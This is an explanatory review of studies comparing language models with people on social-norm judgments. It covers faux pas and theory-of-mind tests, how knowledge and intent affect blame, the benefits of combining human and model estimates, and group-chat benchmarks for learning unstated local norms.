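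An earlier study, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), gave people and models the same situational judgment test, a type that employers use to assess social skills. The test describes 12 difficult teamwork situations, each with four possible actions, and asks for the best and worst action in each. The right answers come from ratings by 109 experts, and the highest possible score is 24. The answer key was not public, so the chatbots could not have looked it up.

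The human comparison group was 276 applicants for pilot training, who tend to do well on such tests and had good reason to try. They averaged 14.2. Over ten attempts each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from you.com 16.8, all significantly better than the applicants. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) did about as well as the applicants.

The chatbots shared mistakes here too. In one situation, none of the five chose the best action in any of their ten attempts, although 59% of the applicants did. Gemini and you.com were also inconsistent, each naming the same action as the best in one attempt and the worst in another.

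Doing well on this test means agreeing with Western experts about what works in a team, which is not quite the same as knowing what people find rude. Picking one of four actions is also easier than thinking of one. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* proposes a method for comparing solutions that people and models write in their own words, which would avoid the second problem.

### Why combining people and models works better

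The follow-up study also found that averaging several models' estimates barely improved them, while averaging people's estimates improved them greatly. Combining people's and models' estimates worked substantially better than using either alone.

A standard formula from statistics explains why. Suppose n people or models have the same typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, and their errors have no overall bias. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by

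√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The errors of the four models in the 2025 study have an average correlation of 0.49, so averaging the models' estimates would reduce the typical error by about a fifth, to about √(0.49 + 0.51/4) = 0.79 of its original size. Adding more models of the same kind could never reduce it below √0.49 = 0.70 of that size. If the errors were unrelated, averaging four estimates would halve the error, and averaging 20 would reduce it to 0.22 of its original size.

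Averaging can make a group of poor estimators more accurate than a single good one. Suppose each person's typical error is three times a model's, but people's errors are unrelated to each other. The average of 20 people then has 3/√20 ≈ 0.67 times the model's error. If the model's errors are also unrelated to theirs, averaging the group's estimate with the model's reduces this to 0.60. Real people's errors overlap to some extent, so the actual gain will be smaller.

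The principle also applies outside social norms. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) studies 15 models' forecasts on 254 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. Douven argues that groups of models should benefit from averaging to the extent that their errors are weakly correlated.

However, adding people does not guarantee an improvement. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) combined people's and models' answers on a different task. Majority voting raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.611 for people and from 0.61 to 0.652 for models. A simple average of everyone's answers gave results between those of the human and model groups. A combination did better than the strong models alone only when the researchers chose the models by their scores on a general knowledge test.

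These results suggest that a company checking whether an advertisement will offend would benefit more from asking a good model and a few dozen people than from asking several models. The people should give their estimates separately, because discussing the question first could lead them to make the same mistakes.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Even a perfect estimate of the average leaves out how much people disagree. The average rating for swearing at a family dinner is 5 out of 9 if everyone rates it 5, but also if half rate it 2 and half rate it 8. A model that answers 5 matches the average in both cases, even though half the people in the second case would object to the swearing.

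Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, built their test around this kind of disagreement. They used 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with each statement they saw and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated the statement about success, 12 agreed. The researchers then asked 35 models both questions, treating each model as one more respondent.

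A respondent's score combines how often their own answer matched the human majority with how often they predicted that majority correctly. It is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. For example, someone who agreed with the majority on 70% of statements and predicted it correctly on 80% would score √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 75%. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about success but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it lost credit only for its own answer. On average, models' own answers differed from their predictions only about 10% of the time.

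By this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people, and Claude 3 Opus did better than only about a third. These results are well below the near-perfect rankings in the norms study, but the two tests measure different things. Half of the score here depends on the model's own opinion, the answers are yes or no, and the statements cover general beliefs and sayings as well as social life. Many of the models tested here were also small or old, although GPT-5 was included and had no clear advantage over the smaller ones.

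The choice of task can also produce the opposite result. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes research that treated models as additional annotators of moral issues in texts. On average, the models ranked in the top quarter. People missed the moral issue in more than half of the texts that had one, so a model could rank highly by missing fewer of them.

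Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a single model could stand in for a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they treated this as 90% of an imaginary population agreeing. They then compared how widely the real and imaginary populations agreed on each statement. The correlation was at most 0.43, compared with 0.60 between groups of real people. The models' probabilities therefore give some indication of which statements divide opinion, but a weaker one than another sample of people would.

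*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in reactions to violations of social norms. People's answers were spread evenly across the levels of intensity, while those of several models, including GPT-5.2, were more concentrated.

Part of the problem is a common method in which researchers put the same question to a model hundreds of times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. Dillion and colleagues used 500 repetitions for each moral scenario and found this method among the worst at reproducing human disagreement. A model's repeated answers vary because it picks its words partly at random, and there is no reason for that variation to match the differences between people.

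Asking the models directly about the disagreement worked better. In one version, they estimated what percentage of people would choose each rating from -4 to 4. In another, they estimated the average and standard deviation, from which the researchers calculated a full set of ratings. GPT-5 did best when it gave percentages, alone or combined with the second method. Qwen-3-32B did poorly with percentages, giving usable answers for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, but did better when estimating the average and standard deviation.

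The models' confidence in their ratings was a poor guide to the ratings' accuracy, but the models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree. Someone unsure about a joke for a wedding speech would therefore do better to ask a model what share of the guests might object than how sure it is that the joke is fine.

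## What the people in the conversation knew and intended

A scenario such as "arguing in a lift" leaves out what the people knew, which can matter more than where they were. Suppose Ana's husband died last month, and her colleague Sam asks her how her husband is. Most people would feel sorry for both of them if Sam had not heard about the death, but the question is cruel if he had.

A conversation can involve three kinds of ignorance. Sam may not know the norm, for instance because he is new to an office where nobody asks about family. He may know the norm but not the fact that makes his question hurtful. Or Ana may not know what Sam is doing, for example that he is recording her or that an AI wrote the condolences he sent. Sam's ignorance tends to excuse him, while Ana's tends to make what he did worse, because she can't object to a recording she doesn't know about.

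### Accidents and carelessness

*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how wrong people think an act was, how much they blame the person who did it and how much punishment they want. Ratings of wrongness depend mainly on what the person believed and wanted, but blame and punishment also depend on the harm done. Someone could therefore say that Sam did nothing wrong and still blame him a little for accidentally upsetting Ana.

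One explanation is that people have a separate mental process that traces harm to whoever caused it, regardless of intentions. Another is that they take the harm as a sign of carelessness. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments by Kneer and Machery in 2019 that support both. Participants thought that people who caused severe harm had been more negligent, and they wanted harsher penalties for them even after the researchers controlled for negligence.

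Saying "I didn't know" doesn't always excuse someone. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* notes that people blame someone for harm he did not foresee if they believe he could or should have foreseen it. *The Pragmatics and the Normativity of Ignorance Attributions* gives the example of offering a donut with traces of peanut to someone with an allergy. Ignorance is a full excuse there only if it was reasonable not to know. If the whole office signed a card for Ana, Sam probably should have known, so his ignorance is a weak excuse.

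How much allowance people make for ignorance also depends on who is judging whom. In the research that Kupfer and colleagues review, people judged friends and relatives more leniently than strangers, and strongly partisan Americans gave less weight to an innocent explanation when judging the other side. Participants distracted by a second task could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but judged the accidents more harshly than usual. A model that always makes the same allowance for ignorance will match some human judges better than others.

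Much of this research concerns injuries and other serious harm, but many conversational norms are more like a dress code. In *An Actor's Knowledge and Intent Are More Important in Evaluating Moral Transgressions*, Giffin and Lombrozo (2018) tested whether knowledge matters as much for conventions. Each of 240 American adults read one of 12 stories about breaking a school's rules, including stories about a greeting and a teacher's title. In another story, Jack is hurrying to baseball practice and doesn't notice that his blue shirt lacks the school logo. Participants rated how wrong this was from 0 to 6, then imagined that Jack had noticed and worn the shirt anyway.

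Acting knowingly raised the wrongness rating by an average of 3.01 points for moral rules, such as the one against pushing, and by 2.11 points for conventions. It added an average of 2.68 hours to the punishment for breaking moral rules and 1.45 hours for breaking conventions. Giffin and Lombrozo argue that a person who knowingly hits someone intends harm, while Jack only intends to break a rule that the school could have written differently. Young and Saxe (2011) had suggested that intent might also matter less for offences against purity, such as eating a taboo food, because such offences often affect only the offender.

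By this reasoning, what the speaker knew should matter most when a remark has a victim. Using the wrong title for a teacher is like wearing the wrong shirt, but asking a widow about her husband hurts her whatever the office rules are. Participants rated the accidental and deliberate versions one after the other, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference, though for both types of rule.

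### The faux pas test, question by question

A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker did not know, or had forgotten, a relevant fact. Psychologists developed the faux pas test to study people who have difficulty working out what others think and feel, including autistic people and patients with brain injuries. The adult version has 20 short stories, 10 of which contain a faux pas.

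*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and tells her friend Sarah to keep it secret. The day before the party, Helen is visiting Sarah, who spills coffee on a new dress and exclaims that she was going to wear it to Helen's party. Helen asks what party she means, and Sarah suggests they deal with the stain. The table lists shortened versions of the questions, with suitable answers.

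| Question | Suitable answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone say something awkward, or something they shouldn't have? | Yes | Noticing the breach |
| Who? | Sarah | Finding the speaker |
| Why was it awkward? | It gave away the surprise | Knowing the norm about secrets |
| Why did she say it? | She was upset about the dress and wasn't thinking | Explaining the remark |
| Did Sarah remember that the party was a surprise? | No | Inferring what she had in mind |
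| How did Helen feel? | Confused, perhaps disappointed | Taking the listener's side |
| What did Sarah spill on the dress? | Coffee | Remembering the story |
| Who was the party for? | Helen | Remembering the story |

The story doesn't say whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise. Helen's husband had told Sarah it was, so readers have to infer that she forgot, since a friend who remembered would probably not have mentioned the party. Sarah could have spoiled the surprise on purpose, but people settle on the more likely explanation.

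The remark is also a breach only because of what Helen doesn't know. Sarah could have said the same sentence to any other guest without causing a problem.

### Why GPT-4 failed and LLaMA2 passed

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave a children's version of the test to people and to three models that are several generations old. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The researchers scored only the last question, which in this story was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer was no for every story.

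GPT-4 scored about 60% and people about 90%, according to Holl-Etten and colleagues' summary. GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that had done worst on most of the other tests, scored higher than the human participants and made mistakes in only one of its 15 sessions.

The two GPT models understood that Jill would be hurt, and sometimes explained why. But when the question was whether Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for this:

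- The models could not work out what the speaker knew.
- They could think of the right explanation, but not tell that it was likelier than the others.
- They could tell which explanation was likeliest, but were too cautious to commit to it.

To find out, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation. Strachan and colleagues suspect that the caution came from training meant to stop the models from making things up.

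However, a model could also pass the reworded test by always answering "didn't know". The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact, in another it suggested that they did, and in the third it gave no clue either way. They gave the stories to 900 people as well as the models.

GPT-4's answers moved in the same direction as people's in each case, so it was using the details of the story. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the story suggested that the speaker knew or gave no clue. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those written without a faux pas. In the stories with no clue, people reported one 19% of the time and GPT-4 15%. LLaMA2 seems to have scored high on the original test because it tended to answer that somebody had given offence out of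 ignorance, which was correct for every story in that test.

As a judge of manners, LLaMA2 would have excused deliberate insults and found fault with harmless remarks. GPT-4's answer of "unclear" was defensible because the story doesn't state what Lisa knew, but it was scored as wrong because people infer that she didn't know. Someone who asks whether a friend meant to be hurtful probably wants to hear that she most likely didn't know. Even when the question was about likelihood, GPT-4 was unsure about 42 of 90 stories that contained no clue (47%), while only 28 of 303 human answers (9%) were unsure.

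### What later tests add

Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the adult version in November 2023. The scoring may partly explain why its accuracy was close to people's despite the weakness found months earlier. Each faux pas story was scored on its first six questions, with one point for each, and only one of them was about whether the speaker remembered the crucial fact. A model that got this question wrong in all ten stories and everything else right would still score 50 out of 60, or 83%. An overall score close to people's could therefore hide repeated mistakes about what the speaker remembered.

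The researchers also worded their instructions to discourage rambling, because in a pilot the models tended to offer several possible answers. Even so, GPT-4 used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses, depending on the test. Holl-Etten and colleagues see this as a drawback for autistic users, who benefit most from clear answers.

More recent models do very well on related tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 and a Claude model made no mistakes on stories in which a character looks for an object that someone moved while she was away. They also did well on the Strange Stories, which ask why a character said something untrue or sarcastic. According to the study, the models may know the moved-object story from their training text, since it is the most famous test of its kind.

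Neither test shows whether these models would commit to an answer about Lisa. In 2023, GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on the moved-object stories while doing badly on faux pas. A character who was out of the room cannot have seen the object move, so there is no reason for caution, whereas Lisa might have heard about the curtains from someone else.

People are less accurate than GPT-5 at keeping their own knowledge apart from a character's. In a version of the moved-object story, adults estimated the probability that the character would look in each container. If they knew where the object really was, they gave that container a higher probability, although the character couldn't have known, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of this bias in GPT-5, which gave about 100%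 to the container where the character had left the object. The older GPT-4o was erratic, giving the right container only 43% when the story didn't specify the new location, but about 77% when it did.

GPT-5's accuracy could make its judgments of manners less like people's. Someone who knows that the curtains are new may feel that Lisa should have realised, and blame her. A model less biased by its own knowledge might excuse her more readily. That would arguably be fairer to Lisa, but it would poorly predict how Jill's family will talk about her. Researchers would have to collect ratings of blame to test this, because the moved-object tests only measure predictions of where the character will look.

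### Reading intention back from the harm

People's views of what someone intended also depend on the outcome. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment but not caring. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that when the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same.

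A similar effect may occur when someone answers a text at the table, knowing that a friend will feel ignored but not caring. The friend is likely to say that the person ignored them on purpose, even if the person only wanted to reply.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for the effect in three small open models from Meta, Mistral and Google. It used 80 scenarios from an earlier study of 283 people, half with a harmful side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

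The effect was weak in models trained only to predict text and clearly present in the versions trained further to follow instructions. The researchers then ran a scenario through both versions of a model and copied the internal activity at one stage of processing, called a layer, from the text-prediction version into the instruction-following one. Copying the activity at a single critical layer was enough to remove the effect.

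These results count against the idea that text alone teaches models to judge intentions as people do, at least for models of this size. The further training seems to have brought out the human habit of letting the damage affect judgments of intention. A model needs this habit to predict that the friend at the table will take offence, but a manager settling a dispute between colleagues might prefer a model that rates intention without considering the damage.

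Larger models have also agreed with people about whether a harm was part of someone's plan. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 people with GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but doing so will close it to residents for a while. The closure is a necessary means to the improvement in some versions and only a side effect in others. The researchers also varied whether a city order would have closed the park anyway.

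People and both models rated the harm as more intended, and Noor's decision as less acceptable, when the harm was a means to an end or when she could have avoided it. However, the two ratings were less closely linked in the models, which could rate the harm as intended without lowering their acceptability ratings as much as people tended to. The models' ratings also correlated more strongly with each other for acceptability (0.63) than for intention (0.30).

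The evidence is modest, since the comparison covered ten scenarios and GPT-4 was tested on stories it had written. None of the stories centers on a remark between two people. Still, a model that treats intention and acceptability as loosely related might correctly identify a mocking remark as deliberate and then judge it too leniently.

### Not knowing the rule

Jack knew the rule about school logos but was wrong about which shirt he had picked up, so he has to check his shirt. A new pupil who had never heard of the rule would need someone to explain it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, an article on punishment and forgiveness in organisations, argues that a deliberate breach shows that the person knew the norm and chose to ignore it. Someone who didn't know the norm may only need to be told about it, and punishing them could itself seem unfair.

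This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it treats all unintentional breaches as the result of ignorance of the norm, though Jack's case shows that some have other causes. Giffin and Lombrozo deliberately limited their unknowing cases to accidents and mistakes about something other than the rule, so the effect may differ in size for newcomers who haven't learned a group's norms.

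*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of models with people, included awareness of a norm, though in judgments about causes rather than manners. In the paper, an agent is aware if they know that their action will break a norm or is abnormal. The 144 causal stories came from published psychology experiments. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused this, even though the horse broke under the weight of both children.

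Nie and colleagues measured the effect of awareness by comparing the share of "yes, this person caused it" answers in stories where the agent was aware and in stories where they were not. If those shares were 70% and 50%, the effect would be 0.2. They calculated this effect for people and for each model, along with the effects of other features, such as whether the agent acted or failed to act. Overall, the models weighted these features quite differently than people did.

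The models' answers did not match people's well either. GPT-4 came closest, agreeing with the human verdict of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" on 43% of the causal stories. On a second set of 62 moral dilemmas it agreed on 42%, less than the 47% that a program answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored. The moral dilemmas did not vary whether the agent knew about a norm, so they provide no evidence on how the models would judge a newcomer.

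Nie and colleagues gave an older OpenAI model short passages from the causal stories and asked it to label the agent as aware or unaware. It was right 97% of the time, but its verdicts on whole stories agreed with people's only 38% of the time. The labelling task was easier because a person had already picked out the relevant passage. Even so, recognising that someone didn't know a rule is not enough for a model to judge a story as people do.

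The *MoCa* definition also combines two kinds of ignorance. Billy might be unaware that he was breaking a rule because nobody had told him about it, or because he mistook this horse for one he was allowed to ride. People may well judge these cases differently, and a single score for awareness would not show the difference.

Newer tests of norms can leave out what the violator knew. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on stories involving norms such as queuing and knocking before entering a room. GPT-4o was typically right more than 96% of the time when the stories were in text. The stories varied whether the character obeyed the norm and how bystanders responded, but never whether the character knew the norm. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still judge a tourist who misunderstood the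 queue the same way as someone who knowingly pushed in.

None of these studies separates ignorance of a norm from ignorance of a fact and then compares how people and models judge each.

### When the other person doesn't know

Ana's knowledge matters partly because it determines what she has agreed to. Kupfer and colleagues note that the affected person's consent also influences moral judgment, but they concentrate on the wrongdoer's mind, which researchers have studied more. Sam probably breaks no norm by recording Ana if she has agreed to it. But if he records her with his phone hidden under a folder, she may say things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

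The breach doesn't depend on Ana finding out, because her colleagues could still judge the recording unacceptable, but she can't react to it unless she knows.

The Finnish students who were annoyed by Matti's phone knew that he was ignoring them but not what he was doing. That uncertainty may itself make people less charitable. By contrast, the recipient of a secretly AI-written message doesn't know there is anything to wonder about.

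How such a message was written also matters, not just its wording. The people who preferred the models' replies in Zhao and Hawkins's experiment were rating feedback on a performance, not a friend's decision to have a model write that feedback. Ana might find Sam's condolences beautifully put and still mind when she learns that a model wrote them. She might mind less if he had written them himself and used a model to correct his grammar, or if he was writing in a second language and worried about getting the tone wrong.

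The tests of models described here cover only parts of this judgment. Moved-object stories test whether a model can keep track of what a person doesn't know, which GPT-5 does well, but the tests include no question about whether anyone behaved badly. Faux pas stories involve bad behaviour, but the scored question in Strachan and colleagues' test is about what the speaker knew rather than what the listener knew.

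A direct comparison would keep Sam's behaviour the same and vary only what Ana knows. People and models could rate three versions of the story, in which Ana has agreed to the recording, doesn't know about it, or may or may not have noticed the phone. The third version would be especially useful because it would show whether newer models still hesitate where people are willing to guess.

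## Picking up the unstated rules of a group

Someone who joins a group without knowing its rules usually has to work them out from how the others behave. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) gives the example of college friends who respond to bad news with jokes. Suppose Leah tells these friends that she failed an exam, and Omar replies that he is so sorry and will always be there for her. The others may turn his message into a joke, ignore it or gossip about it. His message would be kind in many groups, but here it breaks a local norm, a rule specific to one small group.

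A model can't learn from its training which norm a particular chat follows. It has probably read about friends who joke and friends who comfort each other, so it may know both patterns well. But it is unlikely to have read this group's private messages, and the group may have changed since the model's training ended. A model could therefore predict Americans' average ratings perfectly and still misjudge Omar's message. The best evidence of the group's norm is how members behave in the chat and how they react when someone behaves differently.

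### A chat with a hidden norm

SCENE, published in May 2026, places a model in a simulated group chat without telling it that the group has a norm. Each episode has four steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, invents a setting and some members without knowing the norm, so that the description can't give it away.
2. It then receives the norm and writes secret instructions for three or four other participants, which it also plays. They follow the norm and penalise the tested model if it doesn't.
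3. The chat runs for up to eight turns. The tested model can send a message, react with an emoji or stay silent.
4. Gemini 3 Flash reads the finished chat and labels the examples of the norm, the breaches, the sanctions and the repairs.

A repair is any move away from the breach within three turns of the sanction, such as an apology, a retraction or a change of tone. A sanction can be an open complaint, silence, a disapproving emoji or a mocking imitation of what the model wrote. In some episodes, another participant breaks the norm and receives a sanction before the tested model first acts.

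In one episode, Claude Opus 4.7 plays Julian, an engineer discussing a software fault. The hidden norm is to answer simple factual questions in a word or a line. When a colleague asks whether a test is passing, Julian replies that the test won't catch the fault and explains why. Another colleague ignores this and says she will run a different test. Julian then states the cause of the fault in one sentence, which the scoring model counts as a repair.

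This example raises doubts about the scoring. Julian's repair is longer than the message that supposedly broke the norm, and the colleague may just have been getting on with her work. SCENE's scores are more convincing as a comparison between models than as a measure of how often any model understood a sanction.

### How models respond to sanctions

Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 episodes with each of six models. The table gives the repair rate, which covers only episodes where the model received a sanction, and a correlation that measures learning from the other participants' examples.

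| Model | Repair rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | -0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | -0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | -0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | -0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | -0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

The group sanctioned Claude in 547 episodes and Mistral in 573. It sanctioned nearly every model that broke its norm, so these two must have broken it about equally often, in over half of their episodes. Claude did better mainly because it changed its behaviour after being sanctioned.

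The type of sanction also mattered. Models made a repair after 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often don't recognise irony as criticism. This would be a practical problem, because the research they cite found that online groups tend to use downvotes, indirect replies and silence rather than explicit correction.

However, a model might recognise the mockery and carry on anyway. People can also struggle to tell whether friends are teasing or annoyed, and SCENE had no human participants, so it is unclear whether 61.4% is low. The comparison between types is imprecise because the sanction matched the intended type in only 71.6% of the episodes with a breach.

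### Learning from the others' example

Jacniacki and Bilski calculated the correlation using only the episodes in which a model broke the norm at least once. They correlated the number of times the others had demonstrated the norm before the first breach with the share of the model's later actions that were also breaches. Suppose one episode has one demonstration before the first breach, and three of the model's next four actions are also breaches, a share of 0.75. Another has five demonstrations before the first breach, and one of the next four actions is a breach, a share of 0.25. If this pattern holds across many episodes, the correlation is negative.

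Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had correlations clearly below zero, which Jacniacki and Bilski interpret as a sign that these two learned from the others. Another possible explanation is that some norms happened to suit a model's usual style. A model will tend to breach such a norm late, after many demonstrations, and rarely again, even if it learns nothing. But this should have affected the other four models too, and their correlations were close to zero, so it is probably not the whole explanation. A cleaner test would compare episodes with and without the staged breach at the start.

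### When habit overrides the local norm

A model might also follow a group's norm only because it would have behaved that way in any group. SCENE therefore pairs each norm with its opposite. Some groups use first names and others use titles, and some expect a written reply where others want only an emoji. A model that always behaves the same way will do well with one group in each pair and badly with the other.

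The models followed the norm at a rate of 0.993 in groups with informal address, but only 0.643 in groups with formal address. A newcomer to a choir's chat would make the same kind of mistake by writing "Hi Anna" when everyone else writes "Dr Novak". All six models showed this gap, which ranged from 27 to 44 percentage points. They were also better at giving full replies than brief reactions (0.971 and 0.826), and at giving long answers than short ones (0.913 and 0.817). Jacniacki and Bilski attribute some of these failures to the models' default behaviour as assistants.

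### One reply to an existing conversation

In SCENE, every chat develops differently, so two models never face quite the same situation. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) removes this difference by having models read the same finished chat and write one reply to its last message. Each chat has 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the norm. The 38 scenarios cover 22 norms, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", deflecting praise, and greeting bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm.

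The researchers chose scenarios in which a model's ordinary reply would probably be wrong. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a version of each chat without the demonstrations and discarded the scenario if the model's reply already followed the norm. Low scores therefore result partly from this design and don't mean that models break most groups' norms.

Each model wrote three replies per scenario and passed if at least two followed the norm. The researchers ran the test with four prompts. On average, models passed 33.2% of scenarios with a plain prompt, 32.6% when told to reply only to the last message, and 32.2% when also told to use the earlier chat to understand its tone and local habits. Telling models that there might be "a repeated local pattern or norm" raised the average to 46.1%. The table compares results with the plain prompt and with this hint.

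| Model | Plain prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The hint helped two models greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 18 of the 24 scenarios it had failed with the plain prompt and still passed all the others. Mistral did worse with the hint. The smaller differences mean little, because each scenario accounts for 2.6 percentage points of a model's score. With the hint, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 31.6% to 63.2%.

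A typical failure was to fall back on general politeness when the chat had shown a different norm, even though the models were able to imitate the group. While developing the test, Winiarek and colleagues told models to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern, and scores came close to perfect. The models seem able to follow a local norm once they know to look for one, much as they could object to a wrong word that they would have written themselves. Someone adding a model to a group chat could try telling it to look for the group's habits, but should check that this helps with their model.

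Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all the replies, including its own. When the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 85. They judged that 38 of those 100 replies followed the norm, while Gemini passed 29, so the true pass rates may be somewhat higher. Rescoring everything with Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same overall pattern, which makes it less likely that Gemini came first because it favoured its own replies.

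### Arbitrary rules in a debate

LoSoNA's norms are unusual, but a model may still have read about groups that dislike apologies or enthusiasm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms to try to rule out such knowledge. A group might require every message to contain a smiley, begin with the invented word "gramblix", or use "plok" instead of "therefore".

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, joins two GPT-5 nano agents that are debating difficult multiple-choice questions. If Gemma's latest message follows the group's unstated norm, the other agents share their answers and reasoning. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response." Learning the norm is useful to Gemma because the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly. Gemma mostly watches the early debates and mostly takes part in the later ones.

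Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates, but the newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger Claude Sonnet model barely helped. They then added a component that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. The simplest version makes the draft consistent with the others' conversations. A second version first writes down a guess at the rule. A third also compares messages the group accepted with messages it refused, and a fourth tracks what each member seems to believe about the rule.

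The added components made the newcomer much better at following norms, but not reliable. The simplest version followed the norm about 61% of the time. The version that first wrote down a rule followed it 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the editing model, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong guess about the rule leads to errors in later messages. Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were followed most often, at 61%, while norms that required using a word an exact number of times averaged 17%. Rules of the same form could also produce very different results. With Qwen3 8B, the simplest version began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when required, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

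Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a dedicated component for reasoning about norms, but their instructions may explain part of the gain more simply. They didn't tell the newcomer that the group might have a rule, and they advised it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage. They did tell the editing components to identify a rule or match the others' style. The LoSoNA results suggest that such a hint can make a large difference by itself. Giving the hint to a newcomer that has only its memory would show how much the component adds.

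### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer also has to work out which of the group's habits matter. If one of Leah's friends never uses capital letters, Omar can still use them. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members habits that the group didn't enforce, such as using a star symbol or the invented word "velmish".

Components that followed the real norm better also copied more of these habits. In one case, the model correctly identified the norm of including a lightning symbol, but its description of the rule also required a star, the word "side" and "velmish". The components that attended to refusals copied fewer of these habits, but still copied some.

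The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them used up much of the limit. The newcomer and its editing component were both told about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence that the models imitate without understanding what the group enforces. That criticism is harsh on the simplest component, which was instructed to match the patterns in the others' messages, and the sonnet form is one such pattern. The criticism is fairer to the version that compared accepted and refused messages, because it was instructed to find the smallest rule that explained the difference.

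### Do children copy more selectively?

Children copy useless actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, an adult performs a useless step and then opens a box to get a reward. Most children repeat both steps. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) write that when a puppet then takes a turn and leaves out the useless step, children often tell it that it has made a mistake. This suggests that they see the step as something everyone should do.

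Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike the models, copy selectively. They cite a 2016 experiment in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when doing so had a material cost. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* supports this, reporting that children copy less if the adult leaves the room or if the demonstrator is a child their own age, and may stop altogether once the experimenter says the experiment is over.

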